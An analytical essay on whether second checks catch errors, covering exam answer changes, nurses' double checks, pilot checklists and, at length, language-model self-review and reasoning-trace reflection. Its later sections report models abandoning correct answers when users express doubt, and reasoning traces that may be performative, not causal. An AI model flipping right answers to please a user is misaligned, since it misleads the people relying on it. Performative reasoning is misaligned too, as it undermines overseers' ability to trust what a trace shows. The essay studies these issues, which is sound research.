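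When ETS surveyed 2,000 test takers, 59% thought an original answer was more likely to be correct than a changed one, and only 14% favoured the changed one. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) attributes this belief partly to regret. Students blame themselves more for abandoning a right answer than for sticking with a wrong one, so they remember the harmful changes more easily. The students Kruger's team questioned overestimated how many of their changes had hurt them.

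But these studies count only the answers that students decided to change. *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, a PsyPost article by one of the researchers, describes an experiment in which students marked each answer on a real exam as "guess" or "known". When they were most uncertain, their first answer was wrong more than half the time, so changing it carried little risk. The exam results therefore show that people can find some of their own errors when they recheck answers they doubt, but not that students would gain from reconsidering every answer. A student who is confident in a wrong answer probably won't change it.

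### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 600 sweets when it holds 500. If their second guess is 620, the average is 610, which is worse than the first guess. If it is 440, the average is 520, which is better than the first guess because one guess was too high and the other too low.

More generally, let *s*² be the average squared error of each guess, and let *ρ* measure how far the two errors go together, including any bias they share. The average squared error of the two guesses combined is

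*s*²(1 + *ρ*)/2.

Averaging two guesses halves the squared error if their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and gains nothing if the second guess always repeats the first error (*ρ* = 1). Two guesses from the same person usually fall somewhere in between, because they draw on the same memories and assumptions.

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had people guess twice at questions such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy. When the second guess came straight away, the gain was only about a tenth of what people would get by averaging their guess with someone else's. When it came three weeks later, the gain rose to about a third. The delay presumably let people forget their first answer and some of the reasoning behind it.

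Asking people to consider the opposite is meant to produce a different error without the wait. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty evaluate research about whether it deters crime. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not stop them from favouring research that supported their side, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced the bias. That question gives people a specific comparison to make, whereas "be unbiased" leaves them to work out what they are doing wrong. SLOW also asks about the opposite but didn't help, possibly because a doctor can imagine that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing a better one.

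Averaging doesn't help when the choice is between two drugs or two flap settings. The checker has to notice the error, so the value of a second look depends on how many of the initially missed errors the checker catches. A checker who catches 70% of errors in general may catch far fewer of those the first person missed, either because they are hard to see or because the first person's answer makes them look right.

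### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent check, each nurse works out the drug and dose from the patient's chart without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five milligrams of morphine", so the second nurse only has to agree.

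*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama and colleagues, explains what making the two checks independent is supposed to add. Some errors start with one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, and a colleague is unlikely to repeat them. Others have an outside cause, such as an illegible label, that can mislead both nurses. If each nurse reads the label alone, they may disagree about what it says, but they are much less likely to disagree if one has already told the other.

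Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and only three reported whether or how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Some also measured errors poorly. One randomised trial of insulin injections counted errors by anonymous self-report when nurses double-checked and from medical records when they didn't, which would make double-checking look better than it was. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively.

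*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a later observational study, led by Westbrook, that recorded whether each check was independent or primed. Observers in an Australian children's hospital followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and explicitly prohibited the nurses from telling each other the details. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 doses (1.0%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. A record of only whether two nurses had checked each dose would have shown compliance above 90%.

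There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing, so most of these errors were not dangerous mix-ups. After adjustment, the odds ratio for an error with a double check was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Only 231 doses went without a full double check, and the interval is compatible with a worthwhile reduction in errors, so Westbrook goes too far in writing that such studies have "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" from double-checking as nurses actually do it. Still, the study provides no evidence that the mandatory checks were worth the 6.4 minutes each took the second nurse.

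When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Independent checking can't explain this, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent. Less experienced nurses asked for optional checks more often, so perhaps nurses sought help when they were unsure, as students revise the answers they doubt. Or the nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful.

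Independent checks were too rare in that study to judge, so Westbrook's team ran a randomised simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). Eighty-two nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs that checked independently. The nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checking and 77.7% with independent double checking.

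Pairs of nurses missed fewer errors than nurses checking alone, but the improvement was smaller than two independent checks would give. If each nurse had missed 33.7% of errors, and those misses had been unrelated, a pair would have missed only about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%. Some errors were probably hard for everyone to spot. Nurses also seem to have tried less hard when a colleague would check after them, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with under five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair, and double-checking did not significantly improve their results. Experienced nurses found 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs.

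In the article against mandatory double-checking, Westbrook stresses that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure must describe each nurse individually, because pairs found more errors than nurses working alone. Westbrook mentions the benefit for experienced nurses but leaves out the overall result in favour of pairs. The practical case against the checks is stronger. They added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and nurses said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths.

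Nurses' explanations suggest why primed checks are so common. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers watched nurses in children's wards. The researchers called primed checking "performative at best", a way to get the two signatures the hospital required. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That assumption would usually be correct, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully.

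People doing a primed check can also look at the error itself and miss it. In the simulated emergencies studied in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 medication errors occurred before the double check and could still have been stopped, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

### Looking without seeing

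Airline pilots check the same switches on every flight, and the switches are nearly always set correctly. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes 60 flights that Berman observed. He recorded 899 deviations from procedure, and in 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or confirmed a setting that was wrong. One captain answered "On" to the item for bleed air from the auxiliary power unit, although the bleed air was off.

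Dismukes and Berman suggest that some of these pilots did look but, like the pilot who said "flaps 5", saw the setting they expected. This is more likely when the glance is brief. Memory can also mislead pilots, because setting the switch today feels much like setting it yesterday.

This explanation is plausible, but Berman could see only which way a pilot's head was turned and couldn't tell a pilot who looked and saw nothing wrong from one who never looked. NASA's eye-tracking studies are better evidence that pilots can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. According to an account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots in those studies sometimes looked at an instrument and saw what they expected.

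Crews corrected only 18% of the 899 departures. The other pilot caught 63% of the corrected ones and the pilot responsible caught 17%, so pilots corrected about 3% of their own departures, while their colleagues corrected about 11%. The true rate of self-correction may be higher, because pilots may fix a slip before an observer can record it, and some departures were probably deliberate shortcuts. Most departures were also harmless. Still, a colleague who didn't make the error seems better placed to see it, provided they feel able to speak up. Captains monitoring the flight caught 27.9% of the flying first officer's departures, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of the captain's.

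One first officer in the study pointed at each overhead switch while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to its actual position. The same kind of specific prompt also helped some doctors. It counters expectation by making people look at the evidence again. If that evidence isn't enough, the checker needs new information, such as a diagnosis the doctor hadn't thought of. If the checker is likely to repeat the first error, the check needs someone who hasn't heard the answer. An author who checks a citation from memory has none of these advantages. Opening the article and looking for the exact sentence that supports the claim provides at least a specific prompt and new information.

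## Asking a language model to review its own answer

When a language model reviews its own answer, the same model both writes and checks it, whereas a nurse who hears the dose before checking it is at least a second person. In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, gets a review prompt such as "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find", and writes a critique. It then answers the question again with the critique in its input, and the second answer replaces the first. A shorter version skips the critique and asks for a revised answer straight away.

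That prompt comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. One reasonable reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Another is that a first attempt may contain an arithmetic slip that a second wouldn't repeat.

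### The gains reported in 2023

Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, has a model criticise and rewrite its own output several times. On a task where the model writes a text containing a set of given concepts, they reported that the score rose from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts, it rose from 53.0 to 61.1. The gain came largely from the feedback prompt, which described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller description into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

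In other early studies, researchers checked each attempt against the answer key and stopped when the model was right, so it could revise only wrong answers. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the options it hadn't tried would fix half its errors in two more attempts and reach 87.9%.

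Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards a wrong option. GPT-4 did better, but its accuracy also fell. On a sample of 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, it went from 95.5% (191 right answers) to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% (178) after two.

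A review also requires extra model calls, which may be more useful for answering the question again. When Huang and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question three times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%. A fresh attempt, like a person's second guess made three weeks later, may contain different errors from the first.

### When a review pays

Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before the review. The earlier formula for corrected citations then becomes

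change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate.

The change is positive only if

recovery rate / harm rate > *A* / (1 − *A*).

For self-review to improve a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects (the recovery rate) must exceed the share of right answers it makes wrong (the harm rate). At 80% accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than four times the harm rate, and at 95%, more than 19 times. Using the answer key to decide when to stop reviewing sets the harm rate to zero, so any recovery raises measured accuracy.

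Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many wrong answers open-weight models corrected and how many right ones they spoiled when reviewing their own work. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 230 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. Its review corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and spoiled 44 of the 230 right ones (19.1%), raising accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%.

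A model with the same two rates but a starting accuracy of 90% would gain 3.5 points from corrections and lose 17.2 from correct answers changed to wrong ones, a net loss of about 13.7 points. Review breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 65%, which is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

A model that starts at 90% would probably have a lower harm rate than this, so the example exaggerates the danger. But a lower harm rate may not be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. After review, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its recovery rate was therefore 6.4 times its harm rate, but at that starting accuracy it needed to be 8.4 times to break even. Accuracy fell because the review spoiled 159 answers and corrected 122.

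### Results across many models

Zhang compared accuracy before and after review for 29 models on up to three tasks each. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were under one percentage point and eight were over a point, while two models gained more than a point.

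The largest changes are hard to trust. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model either reversed most of its answers or gave many second answers that the grading program couldn't read. The starting scores on GSM8K also look too low. Llama-3.1-70B started at 35.5%, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The set-up probably lowered the first scores of Zhang's models, which left more errors for the review to fix.

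One possible cause is that a model runs out of space before it states an answer. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the program could read an answer. Readability had the larger effect in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common. Rewriting the prompts to prevent unfinished answers turned an apparent loss from review into an apparent gain. In two very large models from Tencent and Nvidia, review seemed to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but the net gain on questions where both answers were readable was exactly zero.

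A user still benefits from getting a finished answer the second time, but a higher length limit could provide one without a review. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong and checked the individual records for only two of the GSM8K runs, neither of them Llama-3.1-8B's. That model's 381 corrections may therefore include some answers that were unfinished rather than wrong.

### Prompt wording and selective review

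The wording of the review prompt affects how often a model changes its first answer. Zhang tested five review prompts on 11 models using BoolQ, keeping the first answers fixed, and average accuracy fell with all five. The loss was smallest with a neutral prompt that told the model to double-check but to change its answer only if the text contradicted it. Prompts that pushed models to switch produced more corrections but even more new errors. Huang and colleagues tried three reasonable-sounding prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on CommonSenseQA. The model's first answers were 84.0% accurate, and accuracy after one review ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%, depending on the prompt.

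If reviewing everything does harm, a system could review only the answers that look doubtful. A gate is a rule that makes this choice from information available after the first answer, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Suppose the gate sends a share *t* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones to review, and that the recovery rate *r* and harm rate *h* are the same for these answers as for the rest. The change in accuracy is then

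(1 − *A*)*tr* − *Afh*,

which is positive if *t*/*f* exceeds *Ah*/((1 − *A*)*r*). For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, that threshold is 159/122, or about 1.3. The gate doesn't need to be very good at spotting errors, as long as it picks wrong answers at least 1.3 times as often as right ones. With Zhang's gate, the model's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.7%, while reviewing everything lowered it to 88.2%.

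Other gates did much better or much worse. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 80.8% to 86.0% with a gate and would have fallen to 72.3% without one. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, using the gate gained only 0.6 points more than reviewing every answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B would have risen from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause if it had reviewed every answer, but the gate prevented all of that gain. Zhang also chose a policy for each combination of model and task: never review, always review or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers.

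These results may overstate how well the gates work. Zhang could not confirm in every case that the questions used to test a gate were separate from those used to tune it, and calls the results exploratory. Chen and colleagues repeated a published confidence-based gating method word for word on newer models and did not get the reported gain. In their tests, the smallest models changed many answers but had poor signals of which ones to change, while the more capable models changed too few for a gate to matter.

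### Answers that are easy to check

Review works much better when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models SAT puzzles, which list conditions like "A is true or B is false" and require values that satisfy all of them. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going down the list.

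All five models scored higher on the puzzles after reviewing their answers. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers to 17.9% of the puzzles and spoiled none. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, however, the same model corrected 12.75% of the answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

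Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it was to verify an answer to each kind of task in BBEH. Review helped more on the tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). This resembles what helped people, since "Does this assignment satisfy condition 12?" directs attention to something specific, as pointing at a cockpit switch does, while "find any problems" leaves the model to work out where to look.

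The study did not compare reviewing an answer with solving the puzzle again from scratch, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. But a second attempt alone would not easily explain why so few right answers changed, because a model that ignored its first answer would sometimes fail a puzzle it had already solved.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice an error, looks for it in the wrong place, or can't correct it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested detection, location and correction separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, using three older models. GPT-3.5 identified 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, so it must often have reached the right answer by redoing the problem without recognising the mistake.

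Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the 81.5% doesn't show whether a model can tell wrong solutions from right ones. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%. For the same reason, the study has no harm rate, so it can't show whether either model would gain from reviewing all its answers.

In the study's best-known result, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox, the most accurate of the three models corrected the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek was 94.0% accurate but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. Li argues that stronger models make fewer careless slips, so their remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem. This is plausible, and the two kinds of error resemble a forgotten antibiotic and a mistaken diagnosis.

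The evidence is thin, though. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% may describe only part of the sample, because they can't all be whole numbers out of 30 but fit four, three and two out of nine.

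Stav and colleagues report the share of answers that changed in each direction, and their figures show that stronger models don't always correct a smaller share of their errors. The paradox held on the open-ended part of BBEH, where Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9% of its errors and the weaker DeepSeek V3.1 about 22%. But on the multiple-choice part, Gemini corrected a quarter of its errors, a larger share than three of the four weaker models did. It also corrected all of its few errors on the SAT puzzles, where the others corrected 50–74%. The share corrected seems to depend on whether the remaining errors are easy to check.

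Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models can often correct an error once someone gives them its location. When models had to locate the error themselves in Li's study, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with them and five without. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku most likely did worse because they often pointed to the wrong step and then worked from there.

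Models may also treat their own text differently from other people's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected an error much less often in their own output than when the same error appeared in a user's message. On the paper's measure of this blind spot, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for the 14 open models in the test. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix the error but didn't start looking for it.

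Another model's answer can also mislead a reviewer. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, paired open-weight models and had each review the other's work. They looked at questions that the reviewer got right alone but the first model got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, the stronger model of a pair was right only 40% of the time, and the weaker model 17%. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly counted 11 prime numbers alone, but as a reviewer it copied a list that left out the last one and answered 10.

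This is very close to a nurse's primed check. When the models reviewed their own answers instead, they kept over 90% of the right ones. A check by a different model is therefore not independent if that model reads the first answer before working out its own. Choosing between two answers the models had produced separately was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate on average than review in either direction, and it cost less.

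### "Are you sure?"

Users often ask for a review by expressing doubt. A model may treat the doubt as a hint that it was wrong, so this isn't quite intrinsic self-correction. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models from 2025 the same 200 reasoning and maths questions, then replied to each answer, right or wrong, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows how many of the 200 answers were right.

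| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten answers and spoiled nine after the same question, so its accuracy looks stable even though individual answers changed. When told it was wrong, it gave up 93 of its 131 right answers. Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven answers and spoiled two after "Are you sure?". The share of its wrong answers that it corrected was about 19 times the share of its right answers that it spoiled, and any ratio above 5.5 would have raised its accuracy.

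The damage also depends on the questions. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which tested causal reasoning, GPT-5.2 changed four of its 20 right answers (20%) when challenged in this way, compared with 54% in Saadat and Nemzer's test. With so few answers, the 20% is a rough figure, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance alone.

Neither comparison shows how many answers would have changed if someone had just asked the question again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) addressed this by replaying each conversation with and without the user's challenge, across 11 models and nine challenges. How often a model changed its answer when a user stated the opposite opinion had a correlation of almost exactly zero with how often it did so when a user merely disputed the answer. A single score for how readily a model changes its answer therefore depends heavily on what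 the user says.

Their arithmetic questions show that a model can change its answer with or without recalculating. Without a challenge, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's second answers contained new calculations. Under four of the six polite challenges, 70–91% did, and most of those ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without calculating anything. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, which led Sonnet to calculate again, Haiku reversed 98% of the answers for which it showed no new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

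Models are more likely to change answers they are uncertain about, as are students who recheck an exam. In *Who Flips?* (2026), answers that began with more hedging were more likely to change under challenge. Huang and Zhang found that a mild opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers had varied beforehand. But some models also gave up answers that they had produced every time before the challenge.

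### Checking confidence without changing the answer

A self-check can leave the answer unchanged and only estimate whether it is right. It then can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and users can withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person. But the estimate has to be good enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* evaluates confidence scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On a set of hard science questions, asking Qwen-7B whether its answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a score based on the average probability of the words in the answer. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the self-check reached only 0.667. TinyLlama scored 0.363 on those questions, so it tended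 to be more confident when it was wrong. A model that has learned a misconception will probably use it again when it checks its answer.

Asking a model to critique its own answer doesn't reliably help. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models criticise both their answers and their stated confidence up to five times. Accuracy did not noticeably improve. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better on maths but less well on factual questions.

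Confidence scores can also mislead. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, then added that number to its total if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which they took as a sign that it was more confident in its right answers. But Gemini got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by reporting 100 every time. It probably gave a number near 100 for almost every answer and scored well because it was usually right.

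### Newer and stronger models

Most of the detailed counts of recoveries and harm come from open-weight models, many of them small, and Zhang tested no commercial frontier models. The formula applies to any model, but there is no reason to expect other models to have the same rates. Starting accuracy depends as much on the task as on the model. A very strong model may be right 98% of the time on school maths, where review would improve accuracy only if the recovery rate were more than 49 times the harm rate. The same model may be right half the time on research problems, where the recovery rate would only have to be higher than the harm rate.

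Self-review has also raised accuracy in recent tests on hard problems. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 170 competition problems to GPT-5.6 Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and Qwen3.6. The models' initial accuracy averaged 42.2%. Up to three rounds of Self-Refine raised this to 50.3%, and having the models write and apply their own checklists raised it to 45.9%. Across the four models and four kinds of self-review, accuracy rose in 15 of 16 combinations. Because the models started with more wrong answers than right ones, review could help even if it corrected a somewhat smaller share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones.

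It is less clear that the models were finding errors. Zou and colleagues counted a missing or unreadable answer as wrong, so their gains could include the kind of repair that Chen and colleagues describe. Unlike in the 2023 test, a majority vote over three fresh attempts did worse than the first answers, but Zou and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the variation between attempts. Their study is therefore not a good test of what the same amount of computing could achieve without a review.

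*BiVerify* (2026) used the same five sets of problems with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Self-Refine left the model's accuracy unchanged at 36.5% without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 41.2%, a difference of about six problems.

Stav and colleagues ran the closest test of a frontier model's self-correction, in which Gemini 3 Pro gained between one and three points on SAT puzzles and BBEH. Huang and Zhang tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 didn't change its moral judgements under either of the two challenges they compared most closely, however uncertain it had been. But they measured whether judgements changed, not whether they were correct, and they ran most of the models without visible reasoning. None of these studies reports recovery and harm rates for the strongest models of late 2026 working with full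 reasoning. Such models often correct themselves before giving a first answer, which may leave fewer errors for a separate review to catch.

Measuring the recovery and harm rates for a very accurate model also takes a lot of questions. At 95% accuracy, a test with 200 questions contains about ten errors, and correcting three of them instead of two raises the recovery rate from 20% to 30%. The harm rate is just as hard to measure, because spoiling two of the 190 correct answers makes it about 1%. With three corrections and two spoiled answers, the review adds one correct answer overall.

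## Checking inside a model's chain of reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers usually train these models on problems with known answers, using a method that makes reasoning more likely to recur if it led to the right answer. The written reasoning, called a chain of thought or a trace, can run to thousands of words and often includes remarks such as "wait, let me check". These checks don't require a review prompt, and the model can act on them before it answers.

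Suppose a model works out that a meal costs $20, writes "let me double-check", goes over the sum and gets $20 again. The first answer may have been right, with nothing to fix. It may have been wrong, and the model repeated the misreading that produced it. Or perhaps the model would have answered $20 whatever it wrote in that passage, so the check had no effect.

### Checks after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer. People reviewed 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

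Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which probably followed a right answer, so it doesn't measure how often reflection corrected a wrong one. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, so reflection reduced its errors by a net of about 19%. Across the eight models, this net reduction ranged from about 7% to 19%.

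On some problem sets the gain was much larger. Magistral-Small went from 68.9% to 77.5% on a set of olympiad problems. On Math500, the easiest set, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, which would mean reflection removed two-thirds of its errors. But the marking model was wrong about 6% of the time. If it treated an intermediate result as an answer, it would count ordinary working as a corrected error. DeepSeek-R1 made so few real errors on Math500 that such mistakes could account for much of the gain.

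Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even fewer corrections in the checks that models make after producing an answer. An earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning. In a newer model, MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring made up a larger share of the traces with right answers, but this doesn't show that the monitoring produced those answers.

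### Why training on reflection helps anyway

Models trained on traces with more reflection do better, which seems odd if reflection corrects so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by cutting correct traces off at the first, second and later statements of the answer, up to the sixth. They trained two small models on each version, using the same number of tokens each time.

With traces from Qwen3-8B, the version with the most reflection gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than the version with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15. The longer traces covered about half as many problems, so a wider range of problems can't explain their advantage. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection shows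 a model several ways to solve the same problem.

Training on examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct themselves. After a wrong answer, the Llama model's next answer was right 5–6% of the time, whether all or none of its training traces contained a correction. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but the gain from reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1. A check that changes nothing in its own trace may therefore still be useful for training.

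### Checks in the middle of the working

Kang and colleagues count everything before the first answer as ordinary reasoning, so their figures leave out any error that a model fixes before then. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, looked for such fixes by having language models split 1,260 traces into small steps and label how each step related to earlier ones. On average, reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace and a whole answer 6.1 times.

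When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was valid in 64% of cases and the replacement in 84%. The replacements were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). This is good evidence that some checks are useful, but the figures cover only checks that ended in a correction, not those that confirmed a valid step or missed an invalid one.

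Many of the corrections replaced steps that were already valid, according to the language model that judged them. To raise the share of valid steps from 64% to 84%, the corrections must have fixed at least about 56% of the invalid steps, and more if they spoiled any valid ones.

Steps were also less likely to be valid when models expressed doubt about them. In maths and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that models commented on favourably were valid, compared with 66.2% when the comment was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. But fixing a step often makes no difference to the result. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning.

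### Reading the answer before the model writes it

As a model writes, it computes numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's answer from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before another model could by reading the text. Using the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning early cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on these questions and up to 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

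Boppana and colleagues call the unnecessary working performative. But they also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe detected a large shift in the model's expected answer. A "wait" that marks backtracking or a realisation therefore seems to reflect real uncertainty, although writing it may not cause the shift.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the model's activations to estimate how probable the correct answer was at each step, and examined 1,704 steps in 314 traces where the model seemed to have settled on an answer but kept writing. The answer never changed during these steps. They argue that genuine checking would have changed it at least occasionally.

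The rule for selecting steps makes this result much less surprising. A step qualified only if the probability of the correct answer moved by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. If the model had changed its answer at a step, the probability would normally have moved much further, and the step would not have qualified. Each trace had about five qualifying steps, so even if they had all moved the probability in the same direction, the total change would typically have been at most about 0.1.

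The selection doesn't explain everything, because 90.1% of the steps moved the probability by less than 0.001, far below the cut-off. But this is the probability of the correct answer, as given in the answer key, and it averaged 0.85 at these steps. The models were therefore mostly right already, and in those cases even a perfect check would have changed nothing.

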